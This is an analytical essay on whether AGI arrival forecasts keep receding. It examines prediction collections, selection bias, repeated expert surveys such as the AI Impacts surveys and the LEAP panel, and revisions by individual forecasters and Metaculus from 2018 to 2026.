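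Suppose that someone adds the predictions from 2010 and finds that the failures and the full collection have the same distribution. For the full collection to reach the same ratio of 3 to 2 to 1, the 2010 forecasters must have made at least six ten-year and three twenty-year predictions, and no thirty-year ones. In this example, a match means that recent forecasters expect AI much sooner than their predecessors did, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded from it.

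The problem would be small if the horizons were much shorter than the time between one group of predictions and the next, because each group would have failed before anyone made the next. In the MIRI collection, though, AI Impacts puts both the horizons and the gaps at around twenty years. The match in the real data doesn't establish that horizons shrank either, because there were only 15 failures and Armstrong and Sotala compared the charts by eye. Comparing early predictions with late ones, whether or not they failed, is a better test.

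### Who speaks up

Public predictions favour early dates because people choose whether to make them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People tend to state views that they think will surprise others. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the first book. Optimists are also more likely to join the field. Since 2000, AGI researchers have made 13 of the 41 public statements in the MIRI collection, with a median predicted date of 2033, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. Other AI researchers made 16, with a median of 2051.

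The way people collect predictions adds to this bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original database recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. It also included several forecasts of exactly seventy years, apparently from people who had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Only the first answer can be read as a date, so the question largely determined the forecast. AI Impacts removed what bias it could, but some can't be removed. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of this century, only those who expect it by 2050 will mention it.

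Surveys avoid much of this, because respondents usually answer anonymously and agree to take part before they see the question. AI Impacts compared seven surveys and interview series with public statements by similar people. The survey median was later than the statements by 23, 11 and 7 years in three cases, and earlier by 2 years in a fourth. In the other three, it fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts describes the gap as about a decade on one page and as less than a decade on another. The comparison doesn't allow much more precision, because most of the groups only roughly match.

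A constant bias of ten years would make every public date too early but would not change the drift slope. The bias affects the slope only if the kind of source changes over time, and in this collection it does. Interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel held with researchers and others in 2011 and 2012 supply 23 of the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' cleaned version. He asked everyone more or less the same questions, so the interviews are partly a survey, and they all come at the end of the period. If they lean towards later dates, as surveys tend to, the average predicted date gets later even if nobody changes their mind.

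Armstrong's 2012 post notes that before the 1990s nobody in the collection predicted AI more than fifty years ahead. Very long forecasts appear only later because early sceptics tended to say that AI was impossible, which gives no date, while later sceptics said that it would take a century or two.

### The slope in the cleaned data

AI Impacts reduced the list from 95 predictions to 65. It removed survey summaries, duplicates, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few predictions that the search had missed. It also replaced Armstrong's single date for each prediction with up to two. The first is the earliest year by which the person's statement implies that AI is more likely than not to arrive, and the second is the latest year by which it implies that AI is less likely than not to arrive. The figures below use the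 first date, which tends to be too late. For example, someone who expects AI by 2020 but is asked only about 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060.

In this set, the correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon is 0.13. To turn a correlation into a slope, we multiply it by the spread (standard deviation) of the horizons, s_H, divided by the spread of the prediction years, s_t. This gives the change in horizon per calendar year, and the date moves by one year more than that:

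b = 1 + 0.13 × s_H / s_t

AI Impacts doesn't give the spread of the statement years or of the horizons, so the result is rough. Armstrong and colleagues put the spread of the predicted dates at 26 years, leaving out dates after 2100. Part of that spread comes from people speaking in different years. If the statement years have a spread of about 15, the horizons have a spread of about 20, and the slope b is about 1.17. With some sixty statements, chance alone could easily move the correlation between about −0.13 and 0.37, which corresponds to slopes from 0.8 to 1.5. A fixed predicted date would require a correlation of about −0.75. The calculation is sensitive to the few people who said several centuries. If they raise the spread of the horizons to 100 years, the same correlation gives a slope of about 1.9.

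The pooled dates receded by roughly a year per year. Splitting the data at 2000 gives a similar result, with a median date of 2024 for earlier statements and 2042 for later ones. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differs by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, a gap that AI Impacts thinks chance could easily produce.

The slope depends heavily on a few old statements, though. A statement's influence on a fitted line grows with the square of its distance from the average date. If that average is around 2001, the five predictions by the earliest AI scientists lie about forty years before it and Kruel's 23 interviews about ten years after, so the two groups have total weights of roughly 8,000 and 2,300. Only three predictions in the set were made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three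 extrapolated computing power, as if enough of it would produce AI without new insights.

Most of the other predictions were made within about twenty years of each other, which is too short a period to test for drift. If a group predicted the same date for fifteen years, its horizon would shorten by fifteen years, but two people making predictions in the same year usually disagree by more than that.

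All six statements from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of thirty years. The probability of this happening by chance is one in 64, or 1.6%. Turing's forecast can't be among the six because its horizon was fifty years. Perhaps it was left out because his test falls short of human-level AI. If we add it, six of the seven horizons are below the median, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. This is some evidence that the pioneers were more optimistic than their successors, but one debatable entry can weaken it considerably. Computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were less optimistic than the pioneers (see the next section).

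The pooled slope also combines two groups whose forecasts changed very differently. The futurists' median date was 2031 before 2000 and 2030 afterwards, while the AI researchers' went from 1988 to 2051. That 63-year shift is longer than the whole period the original search covered, so the researchers' slope was well above 1. Each median comes from between six and sixteen people, and the people before and after 2000 were mostly different. Open Philanthropy adds that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from 1990s mailing lists, and Kruel's interviewees. MIRI, which paid for the search, had ties to the mailing-list circle and Kruel's interviewees, and a search by people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

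The collection is therefore good evidence that public forecasts as a whole did not keep to one date between 1950 and 2012. It can't distinguish a slope of 0.8 from one of 1.5, or show whether the date receded because forecasters changed their minds or because different people were making the forecasts. That would require asking comparable people the same question several times.

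## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid several of the problems with collections of public statements. The organisers choose whom to ask, so people aren't included just because they were keen to publish a prediction. Everyone answers at about the same time and uses the same written definition. If the organisers repeat the survey a few years later with the same wording, most of the remaining bias affects every wave alike and so doesn't change the drift slope.

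Most repeated surveys draw a fresh sample each time, though, so people who join or leave the profession can still move its median.

### Michie's survey of 1972

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest known survey of this kind in 1972. His 63 respondents gave a median of fifty years until human-level AI. AI Impacts compared this with ten surveys from 2005 onwards and found that Michie's median was the third most distant of the eleven. Most of the modern surveys put human-level AI twenty to forty years away. So ordinary computer scientists in 1972 don't seem to have shared the optimism of the few famous pioneers whose predictions people still quote.

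The answer of fifty years is imprecise. Michie apparently gave respondents no option between twenty and fifty years, so anyone who thought thirty-five had to round up or down. To see how much this matters, we can try three assumptions about what the median respondent believed, and draw a line from each to the median forecasts from the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 (2061) and 2023 (2047).

| What the median respondent believed in 1972 | Date | Drift slope to the 2016 survey | Drift slope to the 2023 survey |
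|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1997 | 1.45 | 0.98 |
| 35 years | 2007 | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| 50 years | 2022 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

Depending on the row and column, the forecast date receded by more than one year per year, by exactly one year per year, as in the joke, or by half a year per year. Michie also asked a different question of different people. His survey is decent evidence that at least half of his respondents thought human-level AI was more than twenty years off, but it can't be used to calculate how fast forecasts receded.

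### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The best data come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times. For the first wave, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 wave drew on the same two conferences and got 738 replies. In 2023 the team widened the pool to six publication venues and got 2,778 replies.

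Each wave asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, assuming that science continued without major disruption. HLMI is reached when machines beat human workers at every task. A separate, randomly chosen group got a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first question and 774 the second.

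Grace and colleagues report these median dates for all three waves:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 (45 years away) | 2060 (38 years away) | 2047 (24 years away) |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 (120 years away) | 2164 (142 years away) | 2116 (93 years away) |

The 2022 survey ran in June and July and the 2023 survey in October, so they were about fifteen months apart. This gives the following drift slopes, where the joke predicts 1 in every cell:

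| | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2016 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | −0.2 | −10 | −2 |
| Full automation of labour | 4.7 | −38 | −3 |

The forecast horizon for HLMI shortened over both intervals. The forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than one year. If researchers had always said 45 years, the date would have been 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023.

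The evidence that the median barely moved from 2016 to 2022 is weaker than the evidence for the jump, because a few hundred people whose forecasts differ by decades are too few to estimate a median to within a year. Suppose 300 people answered the HLMI question in each of the first two waves, and their probabilities for 2060 had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The difference between the two averaged curves would then have a standard error of nearly three points. The curve rises by about one point per year around the median, so the standard error of the change in the median would be about three years. The true slope could easily have been anywhere from about −1 to 0.8. A constant horizon would require a slope of 1, which is just outside that range and therefore unlikely for this period but not absurd.

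Sampling error is unlikely to explain the jump. Grace and colleagues tested it on respondents who had named years for given probabilities, using Yuen's test, which compares two averages after removing the most extreme answers in each group. The probability of a difference this large from sampling error alone was 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.005 for full automation. Respondents who instead gave probabilities for fixed years forecast much later dates, an effect covered in a later section. But even their expected wait for HLMI in 2023 (34 years) was shorter than the 2022 wait for both groups combined (37 years).

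The averaged curve reached a 10% probability in 2029 in the 2022 survey, seven years away, and in 2027 in the 2023 survey, four years away. The waits for the 10% and 50% points both shrank by roughly 40%.

### How much good news the revisions imply

As the earlier section on measuring drift showed, an uneventful year should normally push a median later, so a median that stays at the same date reflects some evidence for earlier AGI. We can estimate how much by treating the averaged curve as one person's beliefs, though this is only an approximation.

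The 2022 curve gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2029, or about 1.5% per year. If the 2016 curve had a similar shape, six years without HLMI ruled out about 9% of it. The updated median is the year when the 2016 curve's chance of no HLMI falls to half of the remaining 91%, or about 45.5%. That is about 4.5 percentage points past the old median, or four to five years later at one point per year. Someone who had learned nothing else since 2016 would have said about 2065 in 2022. The respondents said 2060, so what else they had learned made their median about five years earlier.

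The same calculation for the fifteen months up to October 2023 puts the date about one year later, at 2061, but the respondents said 2047. Whatever they learned in between moved the date about fourteen years earlier, nearly three times the shift from what they had learned in the previous six years. ChatGPT and two widely signed letters warning about AI came out in that interval. The letters contained little news about what AI could do, so if they changed anyone's forecast, it was probably by making the subject respectable.

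In 2016, 67% of the researchers AI Impacts asked said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. This share fell to 56% in 2022 and rose to 60% in 2023. These figures are consistent with researchers being somewhat less excited in 2022 than in 2016 or 2023, but the changes are much too small to account for the jump.

### Full automation of labour

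The median dates for full automation have moved much more. Between 2016 and 2022 the date receded by 28 years, more than four times as fast as in the joke, while the date for HLMI moved slightly closer. The full-automation date then came 48 years closer in fifteen months.

Most of this variation comes from measuring the shifts in years. The averaged 2023 curve for full automation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, so it rises by about half a percentage point per year on average between those dates, and probably more slowly near the median. When the curve is that flat, a small change in probability moves the median by many years. The 48-year shift amounts to perhaps 15 to 25 percentage points, and so does the 13-year shift for HLMI, where the curve is steeper. Researchers seem to have changed their forecasts by about the same amount on both questions in response to the same news.

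Sampling error is larger here as well. If the question went to the same share of respondents in 2016 as in 2023, only about 100 people answered it in the first wave. Chance could then have moved the median by about two decades in either direction. Much of the 28-year retreat may therefore be noise, and it doesn't prove that experts keep postponing their forecasts.

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. Yet the date researchers gave for full automation was later than their date for HLMI by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that people may not connect the two events as closely as the definitions do, and they point out that only the full automation question came after a series of questions about particular occupations. They also asked researchers how far their own area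 had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extrapolated. This gave a median wait of 19 years in 2023, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. Comparing the extrapolated wait from one survey with the wait for full automation from another would therefore show a large drift even if researchers' forecasts had not changed.

### Nearer milestones

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple Python code. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the median forecast date came one year closer on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. But of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The dates for truck driving, surgery and retail sales also moved later than in 2016, while the date for the job of AI researcher moved earlier.

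So in one and the same series the near milestones receded and the most distant one didn't. Part of the reason is mechanical. If people in 2016 expected a task by 2020, respondents in 2022 who hadn't heard of any machine doing it had to name a later year, because the survey asks only about the future. AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, even those that machines had arguably mastered already. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from a charity that advises people on careers, gives simple Python code as an example: the 2022 respondents expected it around 2027, and those in 2023 around 2025, when AI could perhaps already do it. (The section on short-range forecasts covers how accurate such answers were.)

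### Who answered

The most obvious change in who answered was the expansion from two venues to six, which happened in the same wave as the jump. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. Arithmetic also suggests the wider pool doesn't explain the jump. The averaged 2022 curve gives about 35% by 2047, and the 2023 curve gives 50%. For a change in membership to add fifteen points, a group whose probability for 2047 was fifty points above everyone else's would have had to grow by thirty percentage points as a share of respondents. Nothing suggests a change on that scale in fifteen months.

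The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods adds that people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely. In all three waves, this group expected HLMI sooner than people who had studied in North America, so a representative survey would probably have given a date somewhat before 2047.

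AI Impacts tries to limit this kind of bias. In a 2023 pilot, it offered payment to about a thousand people and none to another thousand, then decided to offer everyone $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk had less reason to sign up. The questions barely changed between waves, but the 2023 team altered their order somewhat. That could matter, given how much the occupation questions may have affected the full automation dates.

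Turnover is a bigger worry for 2016 to 2022. Each wave surveys people who have recently published, and many newcomers entered machine learning over those six years. Established researchers may have pushed their dates back while more hopeful newcomers moved the median earlier, or nobody may have changed their forecast. Because each wave draws a fresh sample, the surveys can't show which happened.

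AI Impacts has also published results from a 2024 wave, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that forecast dates kept moving closer after 2023.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same people repeatedly, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel also included 58 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

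The panel first gave dates for AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. The question used the strict definition from the first section, which requires a system on sale to beat the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work. But a footnote to the same article describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sounds harder.

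The experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' forecast reaches a 50% chance in the late 2050s, as calculated in the first section.

The LEAP experts' date of 2050 and the AI Impacts median of 2047 can't show whether forecasts have drifted, or in which direction, because the definitions and respondents differed and nobody knows how much each difference matters. Both dates were 24 years away when they were forecast, in 2026 and 2023, which fits the joke and gives a slope a little above 1. But HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The LEAP definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much, so people with the same beliefs should give it an earlier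 date. LEAP's date also assumes arrival before 2100, which makes it earlier still. On the other hand, HLMI only has to be feasible, while LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and recognised by a majority of panellists, which could take years. The respondents differed too, since fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts in that second wave were computer scientists.

The same thing happened ten years earlier. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050. Three or four years later, AI Impacts got 2061, and in AI Impacts' *some survey results* Grace remarked that comparable forecasts seemed to be later than in past surveys. Measured from the middle of the first range, the slope is more than 4. But Müller and Bostrom used the older and much easier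 definition of HLMI, and the harder milestone in the later survey probably accounts for much of the delay.

LEAP data can't yet show how fast the panel's AGI forecasts are moving, because the next two waves, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered other subjects. The panel has answered one long-range question more than once, though, and the results show the benefit of following the same individuals over time.

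In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists said how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. This is a scale of social impact by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is a level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture is a level 9. Because 2040 stays fixed, the passing of time can't make the answers recede as it does with dates. (A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected to how the institute had reported a different question, about scenarios of AI progress, and it promised a correction.)

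Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since these were the same people, changing membership can't have caused the rise. In nine months, 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a full level, which is about the distance between credit cards and electricity on the scale, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. A survey that drew a new sample each time would have shown the small rise in the average but not these individual changes.

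## How individual forecasters and forecasting platforms revised their dates, 2018 to 2026

Few people have stated their AGI dates often enough to show how they changed. Two who have are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. They helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives around 2027. The writers chose that year because they thought it the most likely, though their medians were somewhat later.

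The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects both men's medians. By AGI they now mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is Kokotajlo's series, with the project's April 2026 revision added:

| Forecast made | Median date | Years away | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
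| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | Date of the "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 | His own statement |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | His own statement |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | His own statement |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.5 | His own statement |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.5 | His own statement |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 | His own statement |
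| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 | Earlier by about 1.5 years |

His drift slope was about −17 from 2018 to November 2020, then −1.4 until December 2022 and 0 for the next two years. From February 2025 to January 2026 it was about 2.6. Starting in January 2025 instead gives about 3.4, because the project places a forecast that gives only a year at the midpoint of that year. A change from "2027" to "2028" counts as a full year, even if he only moved from late 2027 to early 2028.

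The forty-year drop at the start is the least reliable part. The project guessed the first two medians from single probabilities, and the third is for the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things turn out. That point could come before or after AGI.

The slope of Kokotajlo's forecasts depends on the starting date. He put AGI about 4.5 years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026, so his forecast date moved back by about 1.1 years per year, which fits the joke that AGI always stays the same number of years away. Measured from November 2020, the slope is 0.1, which suggests an almost fixed date. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows that he brought the date forward, held it for two years and then pushed it back.

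### Why the dates moved later in 2025

During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by more than three years. The year passing without AGI explains little of that shift. If he had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025, and about 15% for each year around his median, ruling out 2025 would have moved the median by only about four months.

In February he credited an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed, though he suspected that a slowdown in the gains from training ever larger models had already shaped his intuitions. In August he moved to the end of 2029 after talking to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked at the "time horizon" tracked by the evaluation group METR. This is not a forecast's horizon but the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured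 by how long a person would need. It was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress had sped up, but there had been good arguments for expecting it to speed up much more, so a forecaster who believed those arguments would have had to move the date later even in a year of record progress.

The third reason was a new computer model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the difference came from its assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. In November 2026 this assumption turned out to be the model's main weakness.

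### Lifland's dates

Lifland recorded his reasons, including the times when he had forgotten them.

| Forecast made | Median date | Years away | What changed his mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 39 | (starting point) |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 28 | He had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 14.5 | Forgotten; probably fast progress such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 11 | Forgotten; partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
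| December 2024 | 2032 | 7.5 | Early results from a forecasting model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 6 | Later results from that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 8 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 9.5 | Early results from the next model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 9 | The finished model, with his own adjustments |
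| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 7 | Faster progress in coding than he expected |

His slope was about −7.6 from 2021 to April 2025 and about 4.7 from then until January 2026. His 2021 forecast was for transformative AI, an easier target than AGI, so his AGI date that year may have been later.

Only some of these reasons were news about AI. A corrected error in a model, for example, is news about the model. Spending time with people who expect AGI soon may teach a forecaster something those people know, or may just be social pressure. Lifland had been wary of this, and in 2021 he was allowing for the tendency of people who go into AI safety to be those who expect AGI early.

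### Do the revisions run in one direction?

If forecasters take in news too slowly, their successive revisions tend to point the same way. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row, then later twice, then earlier twice. Kokotajlo moved his earlier four times, later four times (counting a step to "around 2030" in November 2025) and then earlier once. Each man has eight pairs of consecutive revisions, and in six of them both revisions go the same way. If the direction of each revision were decided by a coin toss, six or more of the eight pairs would match about one time in seven.

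We can't pool the two records because they aren't independent. Lifland's argument convinced Kokotajlo to move his date in February 2025, and they have since built their models together. If we could pool the records, the probability of getting twelve matches out of sixteen by chance would be lower, at about 4%. The runs are only weak evidence of slow updating.

The test works better on the probability of AGI by a fixed year, and we can roughly reconstruct Lifland's probability for 2036. He gave a little more than 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. His medians imply somewhat under 50% in January 2024, about 50% by mid-2024, more than 50% in early 2025 and about 50% again in November 2025.

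A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% has up to a one-in-five chance of reaching 50% at some point. If it happened more often, events she had given a 10% chance would happen more than 10% of the time. So a single climb from 10% to 50% isn't strong evidence that she should have moved sooner, and GPT-4 came out in the middle of this one.

### Three milestones in the updates of 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its dates in April, August and November 2026. The revisions are easy to misread because they concern three milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is top-expert-dominating AI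 (TED-AI), which is what the project means by AGI.

| Milestone and forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| AC, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| SAR, Kokotajlo | – | – | About the end of 2028 | In 2027 |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – | – |
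| TED-AI, Lifland | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – | – |
| TED-AI, the whole team | – | – | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Kokotajlo's December 2030 date is for TED-AI, while his 2027 date is for SAR. In August he already expected SAR two years before TED-AI, so comparing the two dates would wrongly suggest that his AGI forecast had moved at least three years closer in ten months.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April revision. METR's time horizon had been growing faster than the forecasters had assumed, so Kokotajlo shortened its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo's date also moved because he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut this to one-year tasks because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

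The August changes were small, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of AC by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070, so he saw a real chance that automating coding would take decades.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also changed the question, so that the dates now assumed AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. The project hadn't been clear about this before, and some of its forecasters had already assumed it, so we can't tell how much of the August shift came from the wording. A slowdown could have a modest effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that if companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger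 model to improve later ones, SAR would come about two months later and TED-AI about 3.5 to 5 months later.

### The November revision

The largest shift of 2026 followed a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the fastest of the project's model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%. The post's full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and all the forecasters now thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

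A big jump after a surprise doesn't by itself show that the earlier forecast was careless. Suppose a forecaster saw a 4% chance of news that would raise her probability of SAR by the end of 2027 by 30 percentage points. For her expected revision to be zero, she should lower that probability by only about 1.25 points if the news doesn't come. A good forecaster can therefore move her date slightly later for years and then much earlier in a week.

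That defence depends on whether 4% was a sensible number in August, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that people who changed their dates because of METR should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their own work was going. The project's own record gives him some support. In April the AI Futures Project noted that researchers it respected at AI companies kept predicting automated AI research sooner than it did, but it gave this little weight. It had reasons to be careful, since those researchers work for firms that gain from excitement about AI, and many others disagreed with them. But Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now overreacting, and he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

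In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) says he thinks the forecasters moved their dates too far. He points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while people who expect AGI late mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. They think that step depends on things like collecting data in other fields, and METR found no evidence about this either way. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration. If he is right, the SAR date should have moved much less than it did, and the TED-AI date less still.

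I find the first part of this persuasive. The report bears directly on SAR and only indirectly on TED-AI, yet the team gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which leaves very little time between the two.

### Other forecasters and Metaculus

Kokotajlo and Lifland could be unusual, so FutureSearch's tracker is a useful check. Its fifteen forecasters include FutureSearch itself, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Ajeya Cotra, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. The common target is AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people.

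Most of the dates moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu's did not. During 2025, the dates from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

This pattern doesn't fit the joke. The fifteen pieces of evidence aren't independent, though, because the forecasters saw the same models come out and read each other's posts. FutureSearch's author admits to having a hunch about which way the next revision will go, though it ought to be unpredictable. If the author expected earlier dates, that was correct for the AI Futures Project, which moved its dates earlier again in August and November.

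Metaculus has the longest history of any platform in the tracker. Its main question on general AI requires, among other things, that a single system pass a long, adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, so progress in chatbots alone can't resolve it. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast was about fifty years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by December 2024. The date moved about 39 years earlier in about four and a half years, a slope of roughly −9.

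The community pushed its date back in 2025. Its horizon had been shrinking by almost ten years per year, and extending that trend from the end of 2024 would have brought it to zero around August 2025. Such an extrapolation assumes that forecasters will keep making the same mistake by the same amount, but if they knew that, they would correct it at once.

The problem of changing samples is also severe on Metaculus, because anyone may join at any time and the site gives recent forecasts more weight. Some of the fall after 2020 may have come from newcomers who took an interest in AI because of ChatGPT. Newcomers are unlikely to explain all of it, since individuals such as Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts in the same direction over those years.

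### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

A few forecasters have hardly changed their dates. Ray Kurzweil gave 2029 for human-level AI in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, bet on the same year against Mitch Kapor in 2002, and kept it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. Over those 25 years his horizon shrank from thirty years to five, and the slope of his forecast date was 0.

In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Alexander Kruel that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In October 2023 he still gave it 50% by 2028. A smooth, lopsided curve through his 2011 numbers puts the chance of arrival before October 2023 at about 31%. If he had learned only that it hadn't arrived, his median should have moved to about 2034. To keep it at 2028, he must have seen other evidence in those twelve years that moved it nearly six years earlier,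 which is plausible for a period that ended with GPT-4.

Neither man's consistency is evidence that he is right. Someone who firmly predicted in 1970 that AGI would arrive in 1990 had to abandon that date in 1990 at the latest, so the only fixed dates people still admire are those that haven't passed yet.

### Executives and "two to three years"

Company leaders more often repeat a number of years than a date. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Dario Amodei's statements show why such remarks are hard to score. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023, he thought that AI resembling a generally well-educated person could be two or three years away. In January 2025 he thought that AI might surpass people at almost everything by about 2027, again two or three years away. If the two targets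 were the same, his forecast slipped by about one year per year, a slope of about 1, as in the joke. But the second target is much harder than the first, and a person could have believed both forecasts in 2023.

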